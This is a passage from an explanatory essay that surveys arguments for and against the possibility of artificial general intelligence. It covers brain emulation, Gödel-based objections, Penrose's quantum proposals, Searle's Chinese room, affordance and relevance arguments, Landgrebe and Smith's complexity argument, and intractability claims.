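3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The philosopher J. R. Lucas did argue for an exception, based on Gödel's theorem.

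The second premise rests on two further claims. One is that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which is roughly the physical Church-Turing thesis. The other is that a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics will emulate the machine. Chalmers also cites steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. His premise is stronger than claim 3 requires, because he says that people will be able to emulate the brain, and fairly soon. Claim 3 requires only that some program would emulate it.

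Chalmers lists Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among those who reject this premise. Dreyfus denied that the brain manipulates symbols by rules. But Chalmers observes that the brain could still work by lower-level processes like those in artificial neural networks. Since digital computers already run such networks, Dreyfus's point is a good reason to doubt the symbolic style of programming, but not claim 3.

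The third premise is true almost by definition, since an emulation has to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour to count as one. It does not have to say exactly what the original person would have said at a given moment. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that an emulation might still lack a mind, but that would not change what it can do.

### Imitating a continuous machine

Turing had already discussed whether approximation is good enough. As *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts, he thought in 1948 that brains probably operate on continuous quantities, and in 1950 he flatly denied that the nervous system is a "discrete-state machine", his term for a device that jumps between separate states. He also recognized that a small error in the size of the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse, so a computer that rounds everything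 off might go badly wrong.

His reply used a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft. Suppose someone asks it for the value of π, which is about 3.1416. It will type a number close to that, but not reliably the same one each time. A digital computer can't predict exactly which number it will type. It can, however, choose its own answer at random, with suitable probabilities. Turing suggested these:

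| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406 and vary by about 0.01, much as answers from a slightly worn analyser might. Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very difficult to tell which machine had produced them.

The same reasoning applies to neurons, because they are noisy too. Suppose a neuron's voltage jitters randomly by a tenth of a millivolt. Nothing the brain does reliably can depend on differences of a millionth of a millivolt, because the jitter would swamp them. A program that tracks the voltage to a hundredth of a millivolt, and adds jitter of the right size, leaves out nothing the brain could use.

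In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an idealised neural network could compute things that no Turing machine can, if the strengths of its connections were real numbers with unlimited precision. In effect, the digits of a connection strength can hold an endless table of answers that no program could work out. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that ordinary noise removes this advantage and makes the network no more powerful than a machine with a finite number of states.

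Chaos would prevent a computer from predicting a particular brain's behaviour for long, but not from doing the kind of thing a brain does. Turing remarked that moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether a man dies in an avalanche a year later. Differences that small would soon make a simulation of a woman's brain diverge from what she actually does. But her own brain is subject to the same tiny disturbances, and she could easily have acted differently. The simulation would do things she might have done, so it would still be an example of AGI.

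The reply assumes that the brain's noise is random. If events in the brain that look random actually followed a pattern that no program could produce, and if thinking depended on that pattern, then replacing them with random numbers would ruin the simulation. Turing's example doesn't rule this out.

### How much information a brain could hold

In 1980, Turing's student Robin Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a large class of machines does. These machines work in discrete, deterministic steps, and they have a lower limit on the size of their parts and an upper limit on the speed of their signals. Gandy noted that his proof didn't apply to continuous systems, but that exception looks less serious if brains hold only a finite amount of information.

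There is a good physical reason to think they do. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued, from the thermodynamics of black holes, that a region of limited size and energy can contain only a limited amount of information:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the information in bits, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the region, E is the energy inside (including mass-energy), ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and c is the speed of light. The factor ln 2 converts the answer into bits.

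Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* applies this to a brain with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres. A sphere of that volume has a radius of about 6.7 centimetres. Since E = mc², one factor of c cancels:

I ≤ (2π × 0.067 m × 1.5 kg × 3.0 × 10⁸ m/s) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

This figure is an upper bound, and probably far too high. The same calculation would apply to a ball of water, which is how *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014) models the brain. The paper also allows 1,000 bits for the state of each synapse and gets about 10¹⁶ bits, which it calls a very loose lower bound. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 10²⁶, but the gap hardly matters for the present argument because both are finite.

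If a system has finitely many distinguishable states and a fixed rule for moving between them, a finite table can describe its behaviour. The table gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for each state and input. A Turing machine can follow any such table, approximating the probabilities to any required precision. Nobody could ever write out the table for a brain, but claim 3 is only about what a computer could do with enough memory and time.

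Finite information doesn't quite settle whether a computer could do what a brain does, because the bound limits how much information a system contains at one moment, not the rule by which the system changes. For example, an imaginary lamp could be lit on day n if the nth computer program eventually stops, and dark if that program runs forever. The lamp's state is only ever one bit, yet no program can predict it for every day. The argument from finite tables doesn't apply to the lamp because its rule depends on the date. The argument also wouldn't apply to a brain that kept receiving uncomputable answers from something beyond its own state, which would be very strange physics but is not a contradiction.

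The bound also depends on quantum theory, so someone who expects that theory to fail inside neurons has no special reason to trust the bound.

### An uncomputable wave

Even a familiar equation can have an uncomputable solution. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards demonstrated this for the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, which describes sound, among other things:

∂²u/∂t² = ∇²u

Here u is the height of the wave at each place and time, in units that make its speed 1. Suppose that the wave starts at rest and has the same height f(r) everywhere at distance r from a central point. As it converges on the centre, the height there at time t is

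u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t)

At time 1 the height is f(1) + f′(1), so it depends on the original wave's slope as well as its height. A program may be able to calculate the original height f to any accuracy without being able to calculate the slope.

One way to build such a wave is to search for computer programs that eventually stop and add a ripple for each one found. The nth ripple is lower than 2⁻ⁿ, so the ripples after the first few dozen barely alter the wave's height. But each ripple has a slope of 2⁻ᵏ at r = 1, where k is its program's number in some fixed list. A program near the top of the list may take an enormously long time to stop, so its ripple is added very late and has almost no height, but it still adds a lot to the slope. Calculating the total slope to any desired accuracy therefore requires knowing which programs stop, and no Turing machine can work that out in general.

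The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether such starting conditions are physically possible. They seem very unlikely in a brain. The ripples that make the result uncomputable would have to be far narrower than an atom, and a system with finite information cannot contain infinitely many of them. Electrical signals in neurons also spread largely by a kind of diffusion, which smooths out fine detail, whereas the wave equation can focus it. Even if a height were uncomputable, a computer could still produce its first ten decimal places, which is more precision than a noisy neuron could use.

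### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against claim 3 starts from what mathematicians can do. Lucas published it in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994.

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly if F cannot prove it. If F proved G, that proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G is provable. That amounts to denying G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, and so G is true.

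Lucas and Penrose turn this against the computer, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program captures everything that a human mathematician could ever prove. Its outputs are then the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
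5. She can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition. No program captures what she can do.

The argument goes wrong at step 4. Gödel showed that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that F can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete account of her own reasoning, so she has to know that this reasoning is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If she is a machine, she can't do what step 4 requires, and the argument gives no independent reason to think that she can.

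People can be wrong about whether a set of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a logical foundation for arithmetic and was quite sure of his axioms, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. A mathematician who saw the full list of rules that her own brain follows, perhaps billions of lines long, might not even recognise them as hers, and would find it much harder to judge whether they were consistent.

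Turing replied to this kind of argument in 1950 that people had asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has outdone only that machine. For instance, if we add G as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove G, although it has a new unprovable sentence of its own.

In 1994 Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty with a version in which the mathematician doesn't need to know which system she is. She supposes that she is F, infers from her confidence in her own reasoning that F must be sound, and then derives a truth that F should be unable to derive, even with that supposition added. Chalmers replied in 1995 that her confidence causes the contradiction, because the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

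The argument from Gödel's theorem also has a more practical problem, which is that a program imitating a human mathematician would make mistakes and retract them, as mathematicians do. The theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a fallible program from asserting that the Gödel sentence G is true. And since AGI only requires the ability to do nearly all human cognitive tasks, a computer that couldn't recognize the truth of a few peculiar sentences of arithmetic could still qualify.

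### Quantum effects in neurons

Penrose thinks the argument works, and so he looked for physics that could make human understanding non-computable. Quantum computation in the brain would not be enough, because quantum computers can't compute anything that Turing machines can't. He looked instead at the collapse of superpositions, the change from a combination of possible states to a single definite one, which quantum theory does not fully explain. He proposed that gravity causes it, after a time of roughly

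τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass in the superposition. The more mass is in two places at once, and the further apart they are, the sooner it collapses. Penrose's further suggestion, and the one that matters for claim 3, is that the outcome is not purely random but follows some rule that no program could calculate.

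The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres across, that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material inside them. In the theory he and Penrose have developed since the 1990s, the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, which lasts roughly tens of milliseconds and then collapses. They identify these collapses with moments of conscious experience, and think the collapses influence how neurons fire.

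When a particle that is in two places at once (a superposition) collides with its surroundings, information about its position spreads into them and the superposition stops having any detectable effect. Physicists call this decoherence, and a warm, wet brain contains many particles to collide with. In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions would last there. He got around 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, which puts about a million sodium ions in two places at once, and around 10⁻¹³ seconds for a disturbance travelling along a microtubule.

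Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. They said he had assumed a much wider separation between superposed states than the theory requires, and that his formula oddly implied that coherence would last longer at higher temperatures. Using figures they considered correct, they calculated coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

| Process | Approximate time in seconds |
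|---|---|
| Decoherence, neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decoherence, microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence, microtubule (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Activity of neurons relevant to thought | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

The reply closes most of the gap. To close the rest and reach tens of milliseconds, Hagan and his co-authors suggested that the microtubules might have extra shielding, such as ordered water and a layer of charged particles around them. These mechanisms may exist, but they would have to work extremely well for the theory to hold.

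Two experiments published in 2024 have encouraged the theory's supporters. In one, Nathan Babcock and colleagues studied tryptophan, a component of many proteins that absorbs and re-emits ultraviolet light. They calculated that large, orderly networks of tryptophan in microtubules would emit light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. In the laboratory, they found that tubulin proteins emitted light more efficiently when assembled into microtubules. So some collective quantum behaviour can survive in this material at ordinary temperatures. But it ends within a few billionths of a second, and they did not test whether neurons use it.

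In the other experiment, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before having them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex of turning upright. This is some evidence that isoflurane works partly by acting on microtubules, as Hameroff has long maintained. Wiest argued in 2025 that findings like these support a quantum account of consciousness. But microtubules also carry supplies along neurons and help maintain their structure, so a drug that affects them could change a rat's response to anaesthesia without any superposition lasting long enough to matter.

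The evidence is less favorable to the proposal about gravity. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported on a search, deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, for the faint radiation that one theory of gravitational collapse predicts. They didn't find it, which ruled out the simplest version of that theory, developed by the physicist Lajos Diósi. Penrose's version does not require the radiation, so the search did not rule it out.

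None of these experiments tested whether the outcome of a collapse follows an uncomputable rule, and it is hard to see how one could, because some program can produce any finite run of outcomes, if only by listing them. The evidence for an uncomputable rule is still the argument from Gödel's theorem, which is weak. Deutsch wrote in his essay for the Oxford Martin School that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation don't find quantum effects a plausible source of the brain's special abilities.

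### If Penrose is right

If all of this is wrong and Penrose is right, human understanding depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate. The emulation argument then fails at its second premise, at least for digital computers. Turing's reply about continuity also fails, because a program that replaced the collapses with random numbers would lose whatever made them useful. Claim 3 would then be false if people need that process for much of what they can do and if no program could get the same results another way.

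Claim 2 would still hold, since an artificial device could use the same process. Biologists already assemble microtubules in test tubes from purified protein, and a Penrose machine might contain many of them, arranged so that their collapses did useful work. Every human brain would contain a working example, though nobody knows how the microtubules would have to be arranged.

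## Do living minds do something that no program can?

Penrose's objection depends on physics that nobody has found yet. Other critics think the known physics of living things already sets minds apart from programs. They accept that people are physical systems but deny that the human example shows what a computer could do.

### The Chinese room

The most famous objection of this kind comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give such answers too, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

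Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain stories and questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese by following its rules by hand.
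2. With a good enough program, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's.
3. He still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.
5. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside him understands, which Searle's opponents deny. Searle finds the idea of a second, Chinese-speaking system in the man's head absurd,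 because it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That may be all the man knows, but a program that could answer any question about the restaurant would have to keep track, somehow, of who ordered what and whether he paid.

The task is also so large that intuitions about what would or wouldn't be going on in such a system are unreliable. A language model with a hundred billion parameters does about 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need more than six thousand years to produce the first one.

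Searle also considers a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to what Chalmers means by emulation. He imagines the man operating a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding.

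The dispute is about understanding, or more exactly about intentionality, the philosophers' term for the property thoughts have of being about something. Step 2 supposes that the program has the ability. Searle wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he meant the room to show that a system could also match a native speaker's answers without intentionality. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, a very large Chinese room could be an AGI. The argument doesn't show that anyone could write the program, but it gives no reason to think that they couldn't.

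### Storms and sums

Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Whether a simulation can do the job of the original depends on the job. A simulated storm produces only numbers that describe water, and simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar. But if a computer simulates a mechanical adding machine, gear by gear, as it adds 17 and 25, the user gets the actual sum, 42, just as she would from the machine itself.

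The same is true of chess moves, translations and proofs. A proof from a simulated mathematician is valid under the same conditions as a proof from a real one. Similarly, Rapaport says in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that an emulation of information processing, and of cognition in particular, can be the real thing.

The answer "42" is still correct even if, as Searle would reply, the symbols mean something only to the person who reads them. Some jobs do need more than symbols. A simulated surgeon could plan an operation but would need real hands to perform it. Searle argued that a camera and motors would add nothing to a robot's understanding, but they would let it do a good deal more.

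Searle's argument can't support the claim that a machine without understanding must eventually fail at something, because the man in the room never gives a wrong answer. The claim is plausible, but a critic who makes it would have to name a task that living things can do and programs can't.

### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, propose such a task, which is improvising. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use it to open cans of paint, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can become the chassis of a tractor or a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and his co-authors use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordances" for what things offer, for good or ill, to an agent with particular goals. In outline, they argue:

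1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things, as when someone patches a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight tells you nothing about coconuts.
3. A program works with a stock of objects, properties and relations that its design or training has fixed beforehand.
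4. It can recombine what is in the stock, but can never find a use that the stock doesn't already imply.
5. So no program can have general intelligence.

They compare a program to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in an unlimited number of ways but always by the same studs. Once someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be or how they may combine.

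Step 2 seems right, but a fixed stock can imply far more than anyone has listed. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could discover the coconut trick if it had three pieces of information: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these describes an engine block as a nutcracker. The same general knowledge would also lead the program to use an anvil, a kerb or the elbow of a bronze statue.

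They would say that, in that case, the use was implicit in the program from the start. But in that sense it was also implicit in the physics of engine blocks and coconuts before any person thought of it. Being implicit in this sense doesn't stop a use from being new, just as novelists can write something new in English even though every English novel is implicit in the alphabet.

A fixed range of inputs isn't much of a limit either. If a camera has a million pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, the number of different images it can record has more than two million digits. Human eyes also have a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and if the Bekenstein bound is correct, a brain has a finite, though enormous, number of possible states. If such limits prevented a system from finding new uses for things, people couldn't find them either.

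Learning systems can also find uses for objects that no programmer supplied. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over. Later, the seekers surprised the researchers by learning to stand on a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The simulated physics allowed this, but nobody had programmed it as a use for a box.

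In reply to the general point about machine learning, Roli and colleagues say that the training set-up still implicitly fixes the possibilities, and that the designers choose what counts as success. Both are true of the hide-and-seek agents. The agents also needed hundreds of millions of rounds, whereas crows, which Roli and colleagues cite as improvisers, solve multi-step problems with far less practice. This is a large difference in efficiency, but step 4 requires an absolute barrier.

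They give a harder case, in which a robot has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp. But how would it know that the block's hardness and sharpness matter, and that its having shifted to the left doesn't? If the solution takes several steps and none shows progress until the last, the robot has to rely on luck.

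Suppose a robot can do ten different things at each step and needs the right sequence of twenty. There are 10²⁰ sequences, and at a thousand sequences per second it would take about three billion years to try them all. If the robot could tell after each step whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most 200 attempts. People and crows face the same problem, and they avoid such long searches largely because they recognise partial success. For example, a crack in the shell looks promising to anyone who has opened a nut before. A robot that had learned about nuts could use the same clue.

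### Who decides what matters?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues make a more general version of the argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). In their account, organisms live in a "large world" of vague and unfamiliar situations, where they first have to work out what is relevant, whereas algorithms operate in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem. A program could search for the relevant features, but it would first have to identify where to search, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end.

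Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own. A living cell has to keep making and repairing its own parts or it will die, so some things are good for it and others bad, whereas a program has nothing at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) likewise argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

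But the regress stops once a system has a starting point, which doesn't have to be one of the system's own goals. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It doesn't work out that sugar is relevant, because countless generations of trial and error have built the habit into it. Programmers or a training process can build habits into a program too. The habits have different histories, but history doesn't determine whether a system has an ability in the way it determines whether a coin is Roman.

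Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the "historicity" of its internal organization. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a language model has gigabytes of parameters learned in training and a record of the current conversation, and suggests that "historicity" is just an obscure word for memory. That suggestion is unfair to the biology, since Roli and colleagues mean a body that continually rebuilds itself. But the reply does answer the claim about outputs, because two networks with different training can respond quite differently to the same input.

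Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Roli and colleagues count choosing one's own goals among the defining features of general intelligence, so a machine that only pursues goals people give it wouldn't qualify, however capable it is. The definition of AGI used here doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. An architect who designs only what her clients ask for is still using general intelligence.

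Both papers also claim less than their conclusions suggest. Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program could mimic or approximate the way organisms find what is relevant, and deny only that it could capture the process completely. Both papers compare this limit to Gödel's theorem, and Roli and colleagues add that the true statements number theory cannot prove are extremely rare in practice. If the gaps in a program's abilities were that rare, it could still do nearly everything people can do.

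Jaeger and colleagues say that life needs no new forces or fundamental laws, yet they also think organisms are a counterexample to the physical Church-Turing thesis. If the known laws govern every molecule in a crow, and a computer can simulate those laws down to the scale where random molecular motion swamps any finer detail, it is hard to see why the simulated crow wouldn't improvise. They could call this mimicry, but a simulated adding machine also mimics a real one and still gets the right answer.

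Roli and colleagues do have some experimental evidence. In programs such as Tierra and Avida, digital "organisms" compete and reproduce. They report that these simulations always seem to get stuck at some level of complexity, however surprising their early results. Their argument predicts this, but one might also expect it because the simulated worlds are tiny compared with the Earth, so the evidence is fairly weak.

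### Does an engineer need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith start from engineering. The second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the central argument of the first, which in simplified form is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. Doing so requires a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
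3. The system is complex, in a special sense.
4. Mathematics cannot provide an adequate model of a system that is complex in that sense.
5. So AGI is impossible.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) describes seven features of complex systems. For example, the parts of a complex system come and go and change their functions, energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. Simon contrasts asteroids with the weather, since NASA has deliberately hit an asteroid 160 metres across from 7 million miles away but can't reliably forecast the weather a month ahead.

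Rapaport replies mainly to step 1. He argues that AGI only has to match the brain's function, and emulation is just one way to do that, so a model of the brain may be unnecessary. He adds that there is no single human brain to model. People's abilities vary a great deal, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

Rapaport also doubts the mathematical case for step 4. He finds no proof comparable to Turing's proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. He finds only a survey of existing methods and an appeal to physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but well-established physical laws forbid perpetual motion, and nobody has found one that forbids AGI. People have also built steam engines, one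 of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples, without being able to model everything that happens inside them.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had misread them as demanding a perfect emulation. They said they meant that mathematics can't model a complex system well enough at all, even the system that lets a foraging parrot solve an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. Rapaport had also asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, and they answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it. But the air that cools a data centre is turbulent too, and nobody has to model it to know what the computers will calculate. A brain may be less well protected from such disturbances, but they matter to the argument only if they affect what the brain can do.

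In their reply, they mostly defend step 4, while Rapaport's best objection is to step 1. They do say that a program such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, isn't intelligent because it can't find new solutions to problems it hasn't met. But AlphaGo constantly finds such solutions within Go, since most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so their claim has to be about other kinds of problems.

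Language is a better test, because Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of it as necessary and sufficient for AGI. In the first edition they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately throughout any conversation. The second edition still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language", and now applies their arguments to large language models as well.

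Yet engineers built those models without equations for a human speaker. They chose a type of network and a measure of success, such as how well it predicts the next word, and the training process found the parameters. The resulting models can converse on almost any subject, which counts against the view that engineers must first model the speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith respond that these systems only compute likely sequences of symbols and understand nothing. That may be true, but it repeats Searle's objection and doesn't establish a mathematical limit on what the systems can do.

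Simon also reads Landgrebe and Smith's book as arguing that people's brains can't be computers, because people cope with the many complex systems in the world that no computer can model adequately. He thinks "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, people don't cope, as their attempts to beat the stock market show. If it means getting by, a computer might get by with rough models too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument has this flaw but said the argument was Simon's, not theirs.

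Their argument about reliability is stronger. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, nobody can guarantee that it will behave well, and they want something close to mathematical proof before trusting a self-driving car. Rapaport notes that we have no such proof for human drivers. Whether or not such proof is necessary, a machine can be unpredictable and still be intelligent, as people are.

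### Which part of the example matters?

These critics emphasize different features of living brains. Searle thinks that intentionality may depend on the brain's biochemistry, much as lactation does. Roli and colleagues focus on the fact that organisms make themselves, while Landgrebe and Smith point to a kind of complexity that they think engineers can't reproduce. Human brains have all these features, and they are also warm and mostly made of water. One example can't show which of its features are essential. Other intelligent animals don't help much, because they share nearly all of these features.

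The existence of brains shows only that a system with all of a brain's features can be intelligent. But critics can't infer that intelligence needs a particular feature just because brains have it.

One way to test whether intelligence depends on a feature of living things is to build a machine without that feature and see what it can't do. In 1600, everything that could multiply two numbers on its own was alive, repaired its own tissues and ran on food. Mechanical calculators showed later that century that arithmetic requires none of this, and computers have since shown the same for chess and, by late 2026, for a great many other tasks. Each success settles the question only for that task, so a critic can always argue that the remaining tasks do require such a feature, though fewer tasks remain than before.

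This method doesn't work for understanding as Searle conceives it. He says that whether some other chemistry could produce thought is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. But a chemist can check for photosynthesis by testing for sugar, whereas nothing a robot did could persuade Searle that running a program was enough for understanding. He says that he would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like a person, but only until he learned that it was running a program.

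Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that observers may not be able to tell a sophisticated mimic from a true agent. They reply that their account explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This may be a good reason to accept the account as biology, but it doesn't show that self-repair helps anyone improvise.

Their claim about improvising is easier to test, because it predicts that machines will fail. The coconut would no longer be a fair test for a language model, since the paper has been online since 2022. But someone could ask a robot to fix a leaking ceiling using a box of objects designed after its training ended, and give people the same problem for comparison. If robots kept failing at such tasks while they improved at everything else, that would be evidence that living things have an ability that programs lack. If the robots succeeded, a critic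 could still call it mimicry, but they would have done what the claim predicts they can't.

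## Could it be possible in principle yet out of reach in practice?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that AGI is out of practical reach. Unlike Searle, they are willing to grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute claim 3, that a digital computer could have general intelligence. They reject claim 4, that people can build such a computer with resources they could gather. They say they have proved, in what they call the Ingenia Theorem, that creating a human-like or human-level mind is intractable.

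### Problems that grow too fast

Suppose a lock has n switches, each on or off, and the only way to open it is to try every setting. There are 2ⁿ settings. Compare this with a task that takes n³ steps, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second:

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
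| 150 | 3.4 million | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and intractable if no such method exists.

Many practical problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, anyone can check that a timetable has no clashes, but drawing up such a timetable may take a very long search. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for solving it would give a tractable method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

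The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent scheduling meetings, cooking and dental appointments, and a child colouring maps with three crayons so that no neighbouring areas match. If the parent had an easy way to turn any scheduling task into a map, and to read a schedule off the coloured map, then an easy method for colouring maps would make scheduling easy too. Scheduling is known to be NP-hard, so colouring must be as well.

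### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation s with something a person did in it. Both are written as strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of the situation's string. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of things people might do in situation s.

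The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to use the examples to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human in each situation, a random pick works 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which can be small under the same condition.

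The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The examples contain no errors or bias, a suitable program certainly exists, and Ingenia may use any existing or future learning method. Real engineers have none of these guarantees, so van Rooij and her co-authors infer that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the real one is at least as hard.

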